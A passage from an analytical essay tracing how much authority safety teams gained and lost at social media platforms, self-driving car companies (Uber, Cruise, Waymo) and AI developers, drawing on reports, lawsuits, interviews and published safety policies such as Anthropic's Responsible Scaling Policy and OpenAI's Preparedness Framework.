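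One executive, Guy Rosen, did gain authority. He had come from product management, ran the enlarged integrity organisation, and in 2022 also became chief information security officer. Facebook seems to have wanted a stronger safety function under someone its product leaders already trusted. Stamos lost his team and left, and Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led civic integrity, left in 2021. Famous cases like these leave out employees whose warnings led to quiet fixes. Still, Stamos and Chakrabarti led the two teams closest to the problem, so their departures matter more than two random resignations would.

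### YouTube and its advertisers

YouTube made a similar promise for a different immediate reason. In March 2017 *The Times* of London reported that advertisements for well-known brands were appearing beside extremist videos, and many large companies stopped advertising there. More left in November, when reporters found sexual comments under videos of children. On 4 December Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive, said that in 2018 Google would have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules.

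Advertisers can make a company act quickly because the company sees the lost revenue at once. But they care mainly about what appears next to their own advertisements. In January 2018 YouTube announced that a channel would need 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year before it could earn money from advertisements. The rule reduced the chance that a brand's advertising would fund an extremist video, but YouTube could still recommend the video to people.

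In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that YouTube staff had raised concerns for years about the false and extreme videos that the site recommended. Executives had put off dealing with these concerns because they wanted people to watch more. YouTube's safety staff, like Facebook's, had grown in number but gained little control over the product. The case also doesn't show that pressure from advertisers can give safety teams authority without a visible failure, since advertisers left both times after press reports.

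### Authority at the industry's peak

By the summer of 2022, trust and safety looked like an established profession. Two former Facebook employees had founded a non-profit for people in the field, and its professional association was about to hold its first conference. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, calls this the field's "day in the sun".

Lindsay Blackwell ran the workshops for *Content Moderation Futures* in June and July of that year, with 33 practitioners from companies, universities and charities. They complained that executives were reluctant to pay for safety work and preferred launching new products to fixing old ones. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that at Facebook anything that reduced harm also reduced engagement, the measure everyone else was trying to raise. Blackwell recruited partly from people she already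 knew, so the group may have been unusually critical. But the complaints predate the big layoffs, so they weren't simply bitterness over lost jobs.

A Google data scientist in the workshops said that people notice immediately when a company wrongly removes a post, but the damage from harmful posts left up builds slowly and is much harder to measure, so doing nothing is easier to justify.

### Twitter and the layoffs

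Twitter is an earlier example of a company making a seemingly powerful appointment after a failure. In July 2020 intruders took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other famous people to promote a Bitcoin scam. Four months later Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, to run security. Jack Dorsey, who hired him, stepped down as chief executive in November 2021, and his successor fired Zatko in January 2022. Zatko accused the company of serious security failings, while Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance.

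Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and immediately cut its workforce in half. Trust and safety lost a smaller share of its staff, nearly a third, according to *Content Moderation Futures*. But the company later told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut the number of trust and safety engineers, the people who could build new protections, from 279 to 55. Musk also reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts and dissolved Twitter's outside safety council. Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, resigned within two weeks of the takeover and later left his home because of threats.

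Other companies cut staff over the following months. By February 2023 social media companies had eliminated hundreds of content moderation jobs, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink 'trust and safety' teams* (2023). Amazon's streaming service Twitch laid off trust and safety staff, and some companies cut their AI ethics teams in the same rounds. According to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs raise new alarms about how platforms protect users*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would return to "a more optimal ratio" of engineers to other employees. Those other employees include many policy specialists and investigators.

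For *The end of trust and safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues at the University of Washington interviewed twenty people who worked in the field and combined their accounts with an analysis of changes across the industry. The interviewees described layoffs, reorganisations and narrower responsibilities, which they blamed largely on political pressure and executives' new priorities. One suspected that companies were testing how little moderation they could get away with around elections. Another still hoped to persuade executives that the work was a "profit enabler". Moran and colleagues concluded that the profession was under threat because its career paths and shared standards were becoming unstable. Twenty interviews can't show how many teams lost authority or how much they lost, but they are better evidence of how the people affected explained the loss.

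On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme. It also loosened its hate speech rules, limited automatic detection mostly to serious violations, and said it would move trust and safety teams from California to Texas. Meta changed these policies without input from its own teams, according to 5Rights Foundation's *New 5Rights report exposes how tech companies silence Trust & Safety teams*, which draws on testimony from current and former staff.

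TikTok started laying off trust and safety staff around the world the following month. At a Senate hearing on child safety about a year earlier, its chief executive had pledged under oath to spend more than $2 billion on this work (Ascott, 2025, *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team*).

Few of the people responsible for safety objected publicly. Workers at the profession's conference in July 2025 told Platformer that they kept quiet because they feared for their jobs and physical safety, and because many had never expected much from their employers (*Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, 2025). In Platformer's later *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, others said that they lacked the leverage to change anything, or that they were effective only because they stayed out of the press. Some resisted by working less or quietly obstructing changes, so public silence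 doesn't mean that they agreed.

### Why the teams lost ground

Falling public attention explains the end of Facebook's civic integrity team in 2020 better than it explains what happened later. Haugen's disclosures put Facebook's safety record back on front pages in late 2021, only a year before the big layoffs began. If public attention alone protected safety teams, Meta's should have been fairly secure in 2022.

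Cost cutting fits the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 much better. *Content Moderation Futures* cites a count of nearly 760,000 layoffs at technology companies since March 2020, more than 660,000 of them after Musk announced his bid for Twitter in April 2022. With cuts on that scale, some safety staff would have lost their jobs even if executives had valued them as much as other employees. But Meta made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024, so it could easily have afforded to keep its policies in January 2025.

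Political pressure is the most convincing explanation for that decision. Republicans in Congress had spent years accusing platforms of censoring conservatives, with hearings, lawsuits and attacks on individual employees. As Jackson argues, most of the specific claims had little evidence, but executives had good reason to worry about a hostile president. The US government later put pressure on the workers more directly by moving to deny visas to people who had worked in content moderation.

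Musk's purchase directly explains only Twitter's cuts, though it gave other companies an example. Advertisers left and revenue fell, which seemed to confirm that safety teams paid for themselves, but by mid-2025 some advertisers were returning and no rival had replaced the site. Meta's own changes brought no obvious financial penalty, and its share price later reached a record. The record doesn't show that investors welcomed weaker rules, because share prices depend on much more than moderation and investors were excited about AI at the time. Jackson suggests that some platforms may be too big for users and advertisers to punish.

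Meta's explanation was that moderation had gone too far. It said that it had removed millions of posts every day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Whether that error rate is too high depends on how bad a wrongly deleted post is compared with a threat that stays up. Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half within months, while bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%.

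By its own figures, Meta had a reasonable case for removing fewer posts, and a safety team with authority might have reached the same conclusion. But that team would have helped write the new rules, whereas according to 5Rights, Meta decided without its safety teams.

Trust and safety staff also lost bargaining power. In a 2020 call with Trump about one of his posts, Zuckerberg said he had "a staff problem", meaning that employees were pressing him to act. Technology companies were competing hard for workers at the time. Once they began laying off thousands of people, executives had much less reason to fear that staff would protest or leave.

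Cost cutting probably explains most of the job losses in 2022 and 2023, and politics most of Meta's retreat in 2025. Musk's example probably made both easier. After 2016, politicians, reporters, advertisers and employees had all pushed companies to moderate more. By 2025, the most powerful politicians were pushing for less moderation, and the other groups had less influence. Safety teams had relied on the earlier pressure because they had few formal powers.

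### Child safety in court

Legal pressure over child safety, by contrast, increased. In October 2023 more than forty US states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook in ways that harmed young people. Thousands of families and school districts brought similar claims against Meta and other social media companies.

Court papers unsealed in November 2025 describe a dispute within Meta over whether to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, so that strangers could not easily contact them. The plaintiffs say Meta's researchers recommended this in 2019 and its policy, legal and well-being teams came to agree, but the growth team calculated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year. Instagram made new accounts private for under-16s in 2021 but did not extend the setting to all teenagers until September 2024, eleven months after the states sued.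 The plaintiffs chose which documents to highlight, and Meta says they misrepresent its record. If their account is right, several safety teams agreed on a fix but waited about five years for Instagram to adopt it in full.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about child safety. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said their products had harmed her as a child. Meta said it would appeal. The New Mexico penalty is less than a day's revenue for Meta, so the thousands of other claims matter much more than either verdict.

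Lawsuits can also make companies less willing to look for harm, because plaintiffs can use internal research as evidence. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate committee that the company's lawyers had restricted or suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied the allegation.

New laws have given some safety staff steadier work. At the 2025 conference, workers told Platformer that they were building systems to check users' ages and detect adults grooming children, because laws now required companies to attend to these problems. Protection is uneven, though. Platformer cites reports that X, formerly Twitter, was flooded with advertisements for child abuse material after it cut ties with a company that helped detect such material.

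Citron and Waldman (2026), in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, argue that the field is becoming a compliance function. They say staff who once tried to make a platform healthier now spend their time documenting that it meets legal requirements. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, replies that the worst recent harms came from companies that didn't care about the consequences, not from too much paperwork.

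Compliance roles can carry more formal authority than other safety work. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. Its head reports directly to the company's governing body, which must approve any dismissal. Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer in 2017, would have benefited from both protections. However, the law protects an officer whose job is to check whether the company meets its legal duties, and many harmful designs are legal.

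Meta's reorganisations have mostly moved work from people to software. In May 2025 NPR reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of product risks, including the privacy reviews it had expanded after Cambridge Analytica. Meta said that people would still handle new and complicated issues. That October it laid off some of the staff who carried out these reviews, and in March 2026 it said that AI systems would take over more content enforcement from outside contractors. Automated checks can be stricter than a tired reviewer, but they are also easier to satisfy if product teams fill in the answers themselves.

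### How long the gains lasted

The table follows Facebook, later Meta, because it has the longest and best-documented history.

| Marker | Change after 2016 | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Mixed: safety moved closer to product leaders, but the chief security officer's post lapsed | The new arrangement lasted, with a security chief again from 2022 |
| Resources | Large gain: 10,000 to 40,000 people | At least eight years on the company's count |
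| Right to stop a product | Privacy staff gained a legal review; other safety staff gained no known veto | Order runs until 2040, but Meta began automating reviews in 2025 |
| Information and dissent | Little gain: Stamos lost his team, and staff lost access to internal discussions in 2021 | No lasting gain |
| Persistence | Civic integrity grew after the election | About four years |

Resources are the only marker that clearly improved and stayed higher for years, but total headcount doesn't show what kinds of staff a company has. Meta reported 40,000 people working on safety and security in both 2021 and 2025, although it laid off about 21,000 employees in between. Either it largely spared safety and security or it replaced the people it lost, perhaps with contractors. The total would stay the same if a company replaced an investigator who understands Russian propaganda with a reviewer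 who checks posts against a list.

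## Self-driving car companies before and after crashes

Uber, Cruise and Waymo all tried to build self-driving cars using similar technology, often in the same cities, so they are easier to compare than companies such as Microsoft and Facebook. Uber and Cruise each gave their safety staff more authority after one of their cars hit a pedestrian, and both had left the business within three years of the crash. Waymo set up a formal process for blocking its own releases even though it had not had a similar crash.

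### Uber before and after March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for 20 months. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives as much attention to Uber as to the car.

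The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing the road. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms. By then a collision was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other.

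Experimental software is bound to make mistakes, so safety depended heavily on the operator. Each car had carried two operators until about five months before the crash, when Uber removed the second so that it could put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the remaining operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the videos they did watch showed 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine.

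Those 18 cases were near misses, and nobody was responsible for checking how many others the company had overlooked. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. The head of operations managed safety in addition to his other duties, though he had no experience in safety management. The NTSB's chairman said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

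Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had a separate safety department under an experienced manager, and the staff responsible for training and operational safety had moved there from the operations department. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Each car had two operators again, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and a new camera system sounded an alert when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

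The crash almost certainly caused these changes, since most followed reviews that Uber commissioned in response to it. Several were also cheap. Uber already had cameras in the cars, had used two operators until a few months earlier, and could have hired a safety manager at any time. By the reasoning in the earlier release-gate example, it should have taken these precautions before the crash too.

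Uber did not expect to finish its safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, until 2024. It sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020.

### Cruise and the question of grounding the fleet

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and was programmed to pull over after one, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

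Cruise, which General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016, already had safety staff and a safety management system before the crash. GM wrote in its annual report that Cruise wanted to offer its service "as soon as possible", but that safety would be the "gating metric". At 12:40 p.m. on the day after the crash, safety and engineering staff told senior leaders how the Cruise car had dragged a woman, and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data didn't justify grounding it.

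They may have been right that the risk was low, because no Cruise car had injured a pedestrian before in more than five million miles. But the safety staff could only ask for a pause, and the two people who decided ran the business that a pause would have hurt.

This account comes from a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote and Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The report deals mainly with what Cruise told outsiders. An engineer had worked out by 3:45 that morning that the car had dragged the woman, and senior leaders discussed it before 8 a.m., but Cruise kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately. In meetings with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, staff tried to play a full video over a poor internet connection and waited for questions, but did not mention the dragging themselves.

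On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, partly because Cruise had not told it about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them.

Cruise and GM were Quinn Emanuel's clients. The firm interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators, and it didn't examine whether the cars were safe. Its finding about intent now looks too favorable to Cruise, because in November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

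### Authority that came too late

By January 2024 Vogt had left, and so had senior people from several departments, including legal, government affairs, and safety and systems. Cruise had created the post of chief safety officer and appointed an interim leader while it looked for a permanent one. In December 2024 GM stopped paying for robotaxi development, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

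Cruise created the post of safety officer after its cars had driven more than five million miles, too late to prevent any harm from that driving. Its driverless taxis never carried the public again, so the new officer had no driverless service to stop. The officer could still oversee tests with human drivers on board, and GM may have used some of the lessons in its driver-assistance systems.

The same authority would have been far more useful in September 2023. Grounding the fleet for a week or two would have embarrassed Cruise and lost it some fares. But an officer who could do that, and who had to brief regulators in full, might have saved the permit. It is less certain that this would have saved the company, because Cruise was already losing well over $1 billion a year and GM might have given up on it anyway.

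### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. In 2013 Google tested a system that could drive on highways but needed a person ready to take over. Cameras showed employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones, so Google abandoned the design and concentrated on cars that would need no driver. It was responding to a near miss, and to the same kind of inattention that contributed to Herzberg's death five years later. It isn't clear whether safety staff or project leaders made the decision.

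Waymo published its first safety report in October 2017, five months before Uber's crash. Three years later, Waymo (2020) described a Safety Board that helped settle safety issues, and a field safety programme that collected concerns from employees, passengers and the public. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo's own staff, gives the fullest account of how the company decides whether a new version of its driving system is ready.

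Waymo judges each version against twelve criteria, including its predicted crash rate compared with human drivers, how well it avoids collisions that other people start, compliance with traffic law, cybersecurity, and how often it gets stuck. The owner of each criterion writes a report on it. A steering committee of senior leaders reads the reports and makes a recommendation to the Safety Board, which decides. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax them once the results are in.

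The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a limit on total mileage, less driving in certain cities or a slower rollout. After launch, field safety staff look for new dangers, and possible responses include suspending the whole service. A group independent of the people who run the tests writes the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and looks for weaknesses in it.

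Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past, and that one has also led Waymo to restrict a service already running. A working release gate should do this, but they give no dates or details and don't publish the targets. Product and operations staff take part alongside safety staff at every level, so safety staff have no veto of their own. Even so, Waymo had settled who would decide, and on what evidence, before a decision was needed, whereas Cruise's safety staff had to raise the question of grounding the fleet in the middle of a crisis.

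| Marker | Uber before its crash | Cruise before its crash | Waymo by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Low: head of operations doubled as safety manager | Medium: safety leaders, but no chief safety officer | High: reviews go up to a Safety Board |
| Resources | Low: no safety division | Unclear | Probably high, but staff numbers unclear |
| Right to stop a product | Low: no formal process | Low: staff could ask the chief executive | High on paper, with some reported use |
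| Information and dissent | Low: videos rarely watched | Medium: staff raised the question and lost | Medium: experts present to senior leaders, but protection for dissent unclear |
| Persistence | No safety function to persist | Unclear | At least five years |

### Waymo's crash record

In 2025 Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

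The researchers work for Waymo, but the company publishes much of the data, and the differences are too large for small errors in the method to explain. But Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that self-driving fleets haven't driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would bring about 0.7 deaths, so a fleet no safer than the average driver would have a roughly even chance of causing none.

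The comparison also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so Waymo's lead over a sober driver in a new car is probably smaller. It covers ordinary streets but not freeways, where Waymo had its worst trouble in 2026. It counts only crashes, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing doesn't affect the results unless it hits one of them.

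### School buses and closed freeways

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. Austin's school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo kept them running. It updated the software in November 2025 and then filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

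On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from California's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that such incidents had kept happening despite earlier corrections.

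Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other cities, which California's order didn't require. It was the second time that year the company had halted freeway rides in California over safety problems, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The following week, Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

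Waymo restricts its own service, sometimes by more than a regulator demands. But the wider pause in November came only after the DMV had acted, and the company's reviewers had presumably approved a school bus fix that didn't fully work. A safety team with the authority to stop a release can still misjudge it or lose the argument over whether to stop it. Outsiders can't tell which happened here, because Waymo doesn't publish the Safety Board's decisions.

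### Why Waymo was different

Waymo's owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, was rich and patient. Cruise was also well funded, with more than $10 billion from GM, so a lack of money doesn't explain its weaknesses, but impatience might. Cruise opened its driverless service in San Francisco in September 2021, and within about a year it was charging for rides, had permits for Phoenix and was pursuing a service in Austin. But patience could also result from safety, since investors find it easier to wait for a company that hasn't had a disaster.

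The founders' views explain only part of what these companies did, and they explain Cruise's decisions better than Uber's. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick had a reputation for recklessness, but he had resigned as chief executive before Uber removed the second operator. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work until 2017, had earlier helped to start Google's. At Cruise, co-founder Vogt helped decide to keep the fleet running and personally controlled what the company told the media.

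Regulation can't account for the difference either. Arizona imposed the same minimal requirements on Uber and on Waymo, which began testing cars with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix in late 2017. Cruise and Waymo later had the same regulators in San Francisco. Companies can also choose their regulators to some extent. Uber moved its cars to Arizona in 2016, after California revoked their registrations because Uber refused to apply for a testing permit.

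Waymo may have learned from Uber's crash. Its chief executive said publicly that he was confident a Waymo car would have handled the situation, but within a year the company had hired Deborah Hersman, a former head of the NTSB, as its first chief safety officer. The Safety Board may also date from after the crash, since Waymo first described it in detail in 2020. The crash probably helped Waymo's safety staff gain rank, but it can't have started the company's interest in safety, because the 2013 decision and the 2017 report came first.

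Many other companies did little in response to Uber's crash. By November 2019, 20 months after Herzberg's death, only 16 developers had sent NHTSA the voluntary safety report it requested, although California alone had given testing permits to 62. The NTSB also found that the reports varied widely in detail. Cruise knew about Uber's crash but still left the decision to ground its cars to its top executives.

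A competitor's failure may have more effect when regulators respond with a rule. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars. Cruise's first two reports on its 2023 crash did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later admitted filing a false report under this order. The order gave investigators something to check, which a voluntary report would not have done.

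### What three companies can prove

With only three companies, it is easy to find explanations that fit by chance. If each company is equally likely to have or lack a trait unrelated to safety, the chance that Waymo has it and the other two don't is one in eight. Out of 20 such traits, on average two or three would be unique to Waymo. Waymo's release process is a more plausible cause of its record than most traits, but this comparison alone can't show that it is the cause.

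Luck also affects whether a company has a serious crash. If Cruise's cars had a crash as serious as the one in 2023 only once every 50 million miles on average, they would still have had about a one-in-ten chance of one in their first five million. The crash is therefore weak evidence that Cruise's cars were worse than Waymo's. The leaders' decision the next morning about what to tell regulators is much better evidence about the company, because they made it themselves, whereas another driver started the crash.

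Waymo shows that a company can give people formal power to block a release before it has a serious crash of its own. This example doesn't show how common that is, and Waymo had Uber's crash to learn from. Uber and Cruise show that safety staff can gain new authority within months of a crash, but that the company may not survive long enough for them to use it.

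## Safety teams at AI companies, 2019 to June 2026

Like Waymo, several AI companies decided in advance who could hold back a dangerous product and on what evidence. They did so before any AI model had caused a catastrophe, so their policies are some of the best evidence that safety staff can gain authority early. But AI companies broke up or shrank several safety teams, and Anthropic withdrew the strongest promise in its policy less than two and a half years after making it.

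### What staff said moved their managers

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All worked on "responsible AI", which mostly meant looking for unfair or harmful behaviour in their employers' machine-learning products. More than half did this alone, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs.

Most of the staff described their employers as reactive. The most common reason managers acted was disastrous press coverage, though they also acted to comply with the law and out of fear for the company's reputation. Some staff used that fear by asking in meetings what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out about a problem. Managers who respond to that question are acting before a failure, but the question works partly because ProPublica has already embarrassed other organisations.

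In several cases, a company set up a full-time team after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model due for release, sometimes at risk to their own careers. The companies empowered these teams before a visible failure, in response to something like a near miss.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a conference workshop with 13 groups of four to six people. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto AI systems without being overruled. A few interviewees already had review boards, but these fell well short of that.

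Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found similar problems a few years later. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly but had launch dates to meet, and the ethics staff had no authority to require changes before launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

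An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention said his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone find strong enough evidence. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising.

A small minority of the interviewees worked under a formal process, in which product teams assessed a new product's likely impact early on and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. Many of the others wanted a process modeled on security and privacy reviews. Security reviews had become compulsory at Microsoft after the worms, and privacy reviews had become compulsory at Facebook after Cambridge Analytica.

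Both studies found many of their interviewees through referrals, and Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The staff interviewed also described what they thought had influenced their managers, who might have given a different account. Still, people at many companies independently described the same lack of authority, so it probably wasn't limited to a few bad employers.

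### Ethics teams at Google and Microsoft

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Timnit Gebru as an example of what can happen to staff who speak up. Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and didn't meet the company's standard for publication.

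Mitchell then searched her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

Thousands of people, including many Google employees, signed a letter of protest. Google put Marian Croak, a vice-president, in charge of its responsible AI research, and in May 2021 she said the group would double to 200 researchers. The scandal brought the work more resources and a more senior manager, but only after Google had removed the two team leaders who had criticised the company. Facebook had similarly hired thousands of safety workers after 2016 while its security chief lost his team.

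Microsoft cut its ethics and society team without any scandal. The team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. According to Platformer, it had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and Microsoft dissolved it in March 2023. A Microsoft vice-president had told the team that senior executives were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

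Microsoft told CNN that hundreds of people across the company still worked on these issues, some in new dedicated teams (Duffy, 2023, *‘It’s an especially bad time’*). That may well be true, and Microsoft kept the office that writes its AI rules. But it lost people who worked directly with designers, and the staff in both interview studies thought they were most useful when they could influence a product early.

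### Powers written down before a catastrophe

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

The policy relies on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the company has said in advance that it will require stronger safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic has to apply a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

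Unless staff can show that a new model is well below the threshold, Anthropic treats the model as if it had crossed it, so uncertainty leads to more protection. The intern's team faced the opposite burden of proof.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, staff write a report on each significantly more capable model and recommend what to do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide. Before going ahead, they must share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, but they don't need approval from either. From October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so the job had high rank but little independence from management.

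In the same policy, Anthropic expected that ASL-3 security would need 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer could go to the board.

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had set up a release gate even earlier. OpenAI (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain level of ability, starting with GPT-4. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this to the *New York Times* in 2024, then confirmed it after the article appeared.

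OpenAI published its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" ability in biology or hacking. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

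The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, decides and can reject the recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board can reverse a decision.

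| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Staff who test the model | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write a regular risk report |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a chosen deputy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board | Hears before release | Can reverse the decision | Usually hears afterwards, but must approve in some cases |
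| If safeguards aren't ready | Restrict the model or pause training | No release at High, no development at Critical | No general promise to pause |

Neither company gave its safety staff a veto. Similarly, Cruise's safety staff could ask for a pause in 2023, but the chief executive made the decision. The AI companies, however, had agreed on the tests beforehand, so an executive who ignored the results would be doing so knowingly and on the record.

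METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and their beliefs probably explain why Anthropic was the first to write a safety policy for its most advanced models. Government pressure explains more of the other companies' adoption, because sixteen companies promised to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some governments later turned these promises into law. None of this followed an AI catastrophe, though politicians might have paid less attention if ChatGPT hadn't made AI famous.

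### Using the powers before anything went wrong

OpenAI first held back a model in February 2019, long before it had a formal policy. Fearing misuse, it withheld the full version of GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, and released larger versions in stages over the next nine months. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some called the decision a publicity stunt.

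In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its caution over GPT-2 had been out of proportion to the model's power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected because he thought the company was implying that staff needed overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could stop a release (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). An episode in which nothing went wrong had become an argument for less caution, much as near misses did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

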